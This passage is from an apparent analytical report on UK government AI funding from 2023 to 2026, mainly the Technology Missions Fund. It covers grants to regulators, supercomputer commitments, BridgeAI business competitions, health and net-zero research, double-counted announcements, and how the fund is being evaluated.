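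The AI Capability Fund may have come from the £10 million, since it has a similar purpose and its awards fall in the second of the two financial years in the original plan. If it did, regulators received just over a third of the promised sum through it. But the Regulatory Innovation Office called the fund "new", and DSIT could have spent other money on regulators in 2024-25, so the remaining £6.4 million was not necessarily cancelled.

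The emphasis had also changed since 2024, when DSIT wanted regulators to be able to deal with the risks and opportunities of other people's AI. The Regulatory Innovation Office wanted its awards to test how AI could make the regulators themselves more productive. Ofgem, the energy regulator, is building an AI tool to speed up funding decisions on infrastructure, and the Civil Aviation Authority is using AI to analyse accident reports. These projects may be useful, but they do little to help a regulator judge whether a company's AI system is safe or fair. The nuclear project is closer to the original aim, as is work by the Information Commissioner's Office towards real-world testing of AI data protection technologies.

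In January 2026, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) cited the £3.6 million and an £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which together exceed £10 million, as help for regulators to develop AI capability. But the Pioneer Fund also pays local councils, and its projects include a data system for house sales and guidance on sensors in social housing, so much of it has little to do with regulating AI.

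Regulators were still short of money the following month. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told a parliamentary committee that resources were the greatest hurdle to regulating AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The commission's annual budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson said amounted to a 35% cut. The commission was one of the 14 regulators DSIT had asked for AI plans, but the Regulatory Innovation Office did not list it among the recipients of the AI Capability Fund. If the original £10 million had been split evenly among the 14, the commission's share would have been about 4% of one year's budget, a small part of what it had lost.

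The Technology Missions Fund is connected to AI regulation through research. In February 2024 UKRI promised to improve regulators' access to expertise in the programmes it funds, including Responsible AI UK. Regulators may therefore benefit from the work of the fund's researchers without receiving any of its money.

### The supercomputers

The government's largest AI pledges of 2023 were for computers. Training and testing large AI models takes more computing power than most universities can afford. The £900 million from the March 2023 Budget was to fund an exascale supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, and the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded supercomputers for AI research.

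The exascale machine, planned for the University of Edinburgh, accounted for £800 million of this, according to Computer Weekly's *Labour axes £1.3bn AI funding promised by the Conservatives*. That left about £100 million for the AIRR. By February 2024, DSIT put the government's 2023 commitments to public supercomputers at over £1.5 billion. Most of the increase was an additional £500 million for the AIRR.

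In August 2024 the new government withdrew £1.3 billion of these pledges: the £800 million for Edinburgh and the additional £500 million. DSIT said this was because the previous government had never allocated new funding for them in its spending plans, according to The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding*. But ministers had been presenting the exascale machine as a commitment for 17 months. The withdrawal left a little over £200 million of the £1.5 billion.

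None of the £1.3 billion belonged to the Technology Missions Fund. Unlike the much larger and newer-sounding pledges for computing, the fund was already budgeted for, because it drew on the 2021 research settlement.

Labour later made its own computing commitments. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, part of the AIRR, began operating in July 2025. Britain's AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. This increase does not mean that Britain now has the exascale machine it planned, because figures for AI capacity usually count less precise calculations, which are quicker than those that define an exascale computer.

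By January 2026 the government had made these further commitments:

- £2 billion to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, with a target of 420 exaflops.
- Up to £250 million for cloud computing through the AIRR.
- A sixfold increase in supercomputer capacity at the University of Cambridge by spring 2026.
- £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Scotland, linked to a data facility in Edinburgh.

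DSIT's January update did not explain whether the £2 billion includes the other sums, so adding them could count the same money twice. The £750 million is close to the £800 million withdrawn in 2024, and Scotland has in effect regained a large supercomputer project after losing one. These are mostly plans for several years ahead, and the Starmer government that made them left office in 2026.

The AIRR is free for researchers, businesses and start-ups, so people with grants from the Technology Missions Fund may well use it, but this doesn't mean the fund helped pay for it. The only apparent financial link is through BridgeAI, which helps some companies get access to computing. This help can be credited to the fund only where the fund's share of BridgeAI's money paid for it.

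## Grants for business, health and net zero, and the fund's results

Responsible AI UK received the fund's largest single AI award, but businesses received more in total. Innovate UK ran the business competitions through BridgeAI. UKRI gave £13 million each to research on net zero and research on health.

### Net zero and health

In June 2023 the government announced the net-zero money, about £13.5 million, as 13 university projects. Several of the awards listed in UK Government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* have the same title, and counting those with the same title as one project gives seven. For example, Imperial College London, Edinburgh, Cambridge and Oxford each received money for the same project on energy and transport systems, and Imperial shared another with Heriot-Watt on capturing and storing carbon dioxide.

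The largest award, £2.5 million, went to the University of Leicester for "digital twins" of land, which are computer models updated with data from the real place. Durham University received £1.8 million for a virtual power plant, in which software coordinates many small generators and batteries so that they supply the grid like one power station. Other teams worked on biogas, on where to plant woodland, and on breeding miscanthus, a tall grass grown for fuel.

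Most of this research can only cut emissions indirectly. In the miscanthus project, for example, AI may help breeders at Aberystwyth, Lincoln and Southampton pick promising plants sooner. Farmers would then have to grow the new varieties, and power stations would have to burn them in place of fossil fuels.

The health money went to 22 research projects, according to UKRI, or about £590,000 each. The fund also supported medical AI through its business grants. One recipient, RAIQC, is developing tools to test AI for medical imaging before it goes on sale and to monitor it afterwards. Another, Aival, is building software that lets radiology departments check commercial AI products on their own sites, because a model that worked well in one hospital may do worse in another with different scanners or patients.

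### How the business competitions worked

Innovate UK sometimes splits a competition into two phases. It first pays for short studies of whether an idea could work, then gives much larger grants to develop the best ideas. This limits how much money it loses on ideas that fail early.

Innovate UK's *Accelerating trustworthy AI* offered up to £21 million, in two phases, for tools and methods that would make companies more willing to use AI. The first phase shared £2 million among 42 projects. Companies could apply for £25,000 to £50,000 for up to three months, according to the University of Cambridge's *Accelerating trustworthy AI* (2023). In February 2024, 21 projects shared the remaining £19 million, with an average grant about 19 times that of the first phase. Several winning projects on UKRI's list have "phase two" in their titles, so at least some companies progressed from the first phase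 to the second.

Innovate UK briefed applicants for this competition on 14 December 2022 (slides for *Accelerating trustworthy AI*, 2022), almost three months before the government announced the Technology Missions Fund. Some of the fund's money therefore went to plans that already existed.

Many of the 21 projects dealt directly with the reliability of AI. Algomo worked on false answers from customer service chatbots, Wyser on bias in speech recognition, and Holistic AI on managing the risks of AI systems for insurers. Others, such as an AI assistant for interior designers, are harder to tell apart from ordinary product development. Stratiphy, a London investment technology company, led a consortium that received a £1 million grant and included two universities, a pensions company and two investment firms, BusinessCloud reported.

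The fund paid for five main rounds of business grants:

| Announced | Purpose | Projects | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Trustworthy AI, feasibility studies | 42 | £2 million | £48,000 |
| Autumn 2023 | Feasibility studies in high-growth sectors | 100 | £5 million | £50,000 |
| February 2024 | Trustworthy AI, larger projects | 21 | £19 million | £905,000 |
| August 2024 | AI to raise productivity | 98 | £32 million | £327,000 |
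| January 2025 | Trials of AI tools, mainly by small businesses | 120 | £7 million | £58,000 |

The £32 million competition had two strands. The smaller one, described in Innovate UK's *AI Solutions to improve productivity in key sectors*, offered up to £100,000 for projects of four to eight months. These projects had to start on 1 April 2024 and finish by 31 March 2025, the last day of the fund's budget period. The other strand made larger awards, such as £750,152 for Monumo to design electric motors with generative AI. Ministers announced the winners on 7 August 2024, after any four-month project that started on schedule would have finished.

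The smallest grants paid for practical ideas. The January 2025 winners in UKRI's *Over £7 million awarded to help AI boost growth in the UK* include a London bakery that wanted to predict its daily sales to waste less food. Robotiz3d, a company from the University of Liverpool, was testing whether AI could predict how cracks in a road turn into potholes.

### What became of some of the projects

Space Play, a Birmingham company, used one of the 100 feasibility grants to design foam packaging for delicate artworks with AI. One of the three AI case studies in UKRI's 2025 brochure is about art packaging designed with AI, and it probably describes the same work. Robok, which makes software for warehouses, won a grant in the £19 million round and another in the £32 million round. The second was for SeeGul, a tool for finding bottlenecks in warehouses. Robok therefore counts as two projects in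 the fund's totals.

Some BridgeAI projects have reached the market. NavLive received a grant through a scheme that pairs public money with private investment, and now sells a handheld 3D scanner. Its founder, David Wisth, said in Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* (2026) that the support had sped up the work and helped attract more venture capital. In another scheme, a developer received £50,000 to build an app for United Infrastructure, a construction company, that checks pictures of repaired road surfaces for defects. Jonny Evans, a director of United Infrastructure, said the app reduced repeat visits and fines.

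These results are useful if the accounts are right. But both accounts come from people who received the help, and they appear in a report that Digital Catapult, one of BridgeAI's delivery partners, produced for Innovate UK. Neither account includes figures or a comparison with companies that got no grant. The money for either project may also have come from BridgeAI's core budget rather than the fund.

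### Why the announced sums cannot be added

UKRI's brochure includes eight headlines about AI funding, which add up to £181 million. The fund's AI budget was only £110 million, and BridgeAI's £35 million core budget would bring the total to £145 million. At least £50.5 million of the £181 million comes from double counting and outside money:

- **£32 million counted twice.** UKRI's *£37m funding boost for AI projects ahead of UK AI Safety Summit* combined £5 million of awards with a £32 million competition that was still open for bids. UKRI announced the same £32 million again when it named the winners in August 2024. techUK's *Government announce funding for AI projects to improve productivity of public services* links those winners to the earlier competition.
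- **£10.5 million passed on by Responsible AI UK.** Most of the £12 million announced in May 2024 came out of the consortium's original £31 million, which was already in the £54 million headline of June 2023.
- **£8 million for two Turing AI fellowships.** This was also part of the £54 million, but it came from a separate fellowship scheme, as Science Media Centre's *UKRI announce over £50 million to develop trustworthy and secure AI* makes clear.

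Excluding these sums leaves £130.5 million. Two of the eight headlines are for £7 million each and could also refer to one competition, but BridgeAI's total suggests they were separate. The five rounds in the table total £65 million, while BridgeAI had allocated £74.6 million in grants by the end of 2025. About £2 million of the difference was for a project on sharing data in supply chains, and the rest is roughly enough for another £7 million round.

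BridgeAI's funding also suggests how UKRI divided the £110 million. Innovate UK puts BridgeAI's total at £100 million from the two budgets. If £35 million of this came from the core budget, the fund provided £65 million, which matches the total of the five rounds. With another £26 million for net zero and health, the fund's spending reaches £91 million, leaving £19 million for Responsible AI UK. UKRI probably pays the consortium about £29 million, including the £4 million added in 2024, so about £10 million would have to come from outside the fund, most likely from EPSRC.

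This division fits the published totals and the 2028 end date of Responsible AI UK's grant. It is a reconstruction from rounded figures, so the fund's actual accounts could differ by several million pounds.

### The targets of 2023

UKRI set three numerical goals in March 2023, in an announcement reproduced by the Henry Royce Institute. It said AI would help to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 2% by 2030 and raise productivity by 20% in sectors that made little use of it. It also expected private investors to match the fund's original £250 million. For health, it promised that the use of AI would increase by 2030 but gave no figure.

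The first two goals are hard to test. UKRI gave no starting year for either, and no deadline for the productivity goal. It also did not make clear whether the 2% meant national emissions or only those from high-emitting sectors such as transport, energy and agriculture. If it meant national emissions, seven university projects and some business grants were a very small programme for such a large effect.

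The closest evidence on productivity comes from BridgeAI's vouchers for technical help and computing. Between 60% and 70% of the companies that received them reported lower costs, higher productivity or better efficiency, but only 90 vouchers were delivered, and Innovate UK did not say how large the improvements were. Even if all 824 organisations involved in BridgeAI's grant projects had become 20% more productive, average productivity in sectors as large as construction and transport would barely have changed unless many other companies had copied them.

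Innovate UK acknowledged that limited data, a lack of trust and complicated regulation still made it hard to turn pilots into working systems. It also cited official figures showing that the share of British businesses using AI rose from 15% in September 2024 to over 20% in June 2025. Much of this increase would have happened without BridgeAI, since generative AI was spreading quickly in many countries.

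The evidence on private investment is better. In June 2025 Digital Catapult's *Innovate UK BridgeAI* (2025) reported £48.7 million of co-investment alongside £73.8 million of grants, or 66p for every public pound. This is below the goal, but it covers only BridgeAI, and the fund's quantum or telecommunications projects may have attracted more.

Innovate UK's rules made it unlikely that private investment would equal the public grants. In the £32 million competition, a small company doing industrial research could claim up to 70% of its costs, leaving it to find £30 for every £70 of public money. A large company could claim half, which would give an equal match. For work closer to market, a small company could claim at most 45%, so it had to contribute more than the grant. The rules therefore favoured small companies with early ideas, which is a reasonable use of public money but a poor way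 to attract private investment at the start.

UKRI's brochure reported over 600 projects, 621 businesses and 92 higher education institutions for the whole £320 million fund. These numbers measure how widely UKRI spread the money, not its effect. Even counts of activity can mislead. Innovate UK's report claimed "over 820 AI projects" for BridgeAI in one place but gave 417 projects involving 824 organisations in another, so the first figure is probably a count of organisations.

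### What evaluations can establish

In May 2024, UKRI awarded RSM UK Consulting a contract worth up to £240,835 to evaluate the whole fund, according to Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement website. RSM is to estimate the fund's economic and other effects and draw lessons about the missions approach. The contract runs until 31 March 2027, and RSM does not appear to have published any findings yet. In late November 2026, none of the ten reports at the top of UKRI's *Browse our evaluation reports* page was about the Technology Missions Fund or BridgeAI.

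RSM started work after two of the fund's three financial years had ended. Unless UKRI collected data on companies before they received grants, RSM will have to reconstruct their starting position. It will finish well before 2030, so it can only forecast whether the fund will meet its emissions target.

The evaluation of the fund's predecessor suggests what RSM could do. Puri, Urwick and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Evaluation of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund*, compared companies in supported projects with similar companies whose applications had failed. Three years after a project began, the supported companies had received 57% more outside investment on average, and small companies 79% more. The supported companies raised £3.6 billion over those three years. The researchers credited £1.2 billion of this to the Challenge Fund, and the companies would probably have raised the rest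 anyway.

Some of the 57% may reflect good selection rather than the grant, because assessors try to pick the most promising companies and researchers can only match companies on characteristics that appear in the data. This kind of comparison is still much stronger evidence than testimonials or a count of projects.

The Challenge Fund also attracted £6.25 billion in private co-investment, about £2.40 for each pound of public money and far above its target. A third of the projects that measured their technical progress reached the stages close to deployment, but Puri and colleagues found little evidence of full commercial use. Over half of the participating organisations said a lack of money was a major obstacle after their project ended.

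The researchers recommended awards of five to seven years for large projects, a budget for the last steps before market, and common measures of success from the start. The Technology Missions Fund's business grants were much shorter, some lasting only three months. Short grants may do less harm in AI, because software usually takes less time and money to bring to market than batteries or nuclear reactors. But Innovate UK describes much the same problem in AI pilots that never reach production.

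UKRI normally evaluates any programme worth over £20 million, according to the National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025). The auditors approved of this practice but criticised how UKRI managed its spending as a whole. Neither UKRI nor DSIT had set measurable objectives for that spending, and UKRI did not routinely track which strategic areas its councils planned to fund. The auditors also wanted more evaluations by theme. Thematic evaluations would suit AI well, because a company or university may receive support from several budgets at once.

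UKRI replied to the auditors that it measured progress against some targets but mostly tracked trends. It was replacing its grant and finance systems and expected the new grants system to be fully working in 2026. DSIT said it would publish measurable objectives for UKRI in summer 2025. Unlike most of UKRI's spending, the Technology Missions Fund already had numerical targets, but they were of limited use without a baseline.

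### After March 2025

The Labour government kept the fund until its budget period ended. It announced the £32 million of business grants a week after shelving £1.3 billion of computing projects, as TechRepublic's *UK Government Announces £32m of AI Projects* noted. Those projects had a separate budget. The fund's last large round followed in January 2025.

The fund was probably not renewed after its budget period ended on 31 March, and UKRI seems to be paying for projects it had already promised to support. UKRI's *2025-26 budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* lists a "Technologies Mission Programme" among the new and older programmes that share £2.0 billion of cross-UKRI funding, but gives no amount for it. UKRI said that nearly all of a year's budget is already committed when the year begins, so this money may only have been for existing grants. In July 2026, UKRI's page on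 the fund still gave the original budget and dates.

BridgeAI's figures fit this explanation. Between the June 2025 review and the end of the year, it kept giving training and advice but made few new grants. Its grant total rose by only £0.8 million, while the number of organisations it had supported grew from over 3,400 to more than 5,000.

The government expanded BridgeAI in the Autumn Budget of 2025, according to OECD's *BridgeAI (Innovate UK)* (2026), and the programme now runs regional hubs to help businesses outside London and the South East adopt AI. Innovate UK also wants it to help build "the UK's next generation of AI giants", a more ambitious aim than helping farmers and builders use existing technology. In March 2026 Innovate UK opened the first phase of a separate competition for small companies working on frontier AI.

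In November 2025 the government announced in *More targeted R&D investment towards driving UK growth and jobs* that UKRI's AI budget would more than double to £1.6 billion, as part of a four-year UKRI settlement of £38.6 billion. That averages about £400 million a year, compared with £37 million a year for AI from the Technology Missions Fund. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the £1.6 billion is for UKRI's AI work in general and the fund was only one part of the earlier spending.

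The Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, presented the settlement as a way of "doing fewer things, better" and emphasised economic growth. The government did not mention responsible AI in the announcement, but responsible AI remains one of UKRI's aims. Innovate UK says UKRI's new AI strategy is intended to "drive responsible development", strengthen national capability and support companies. Neither source gives a sum for responsible AI, and Responsible AI UK's grant ends during the new settlement.
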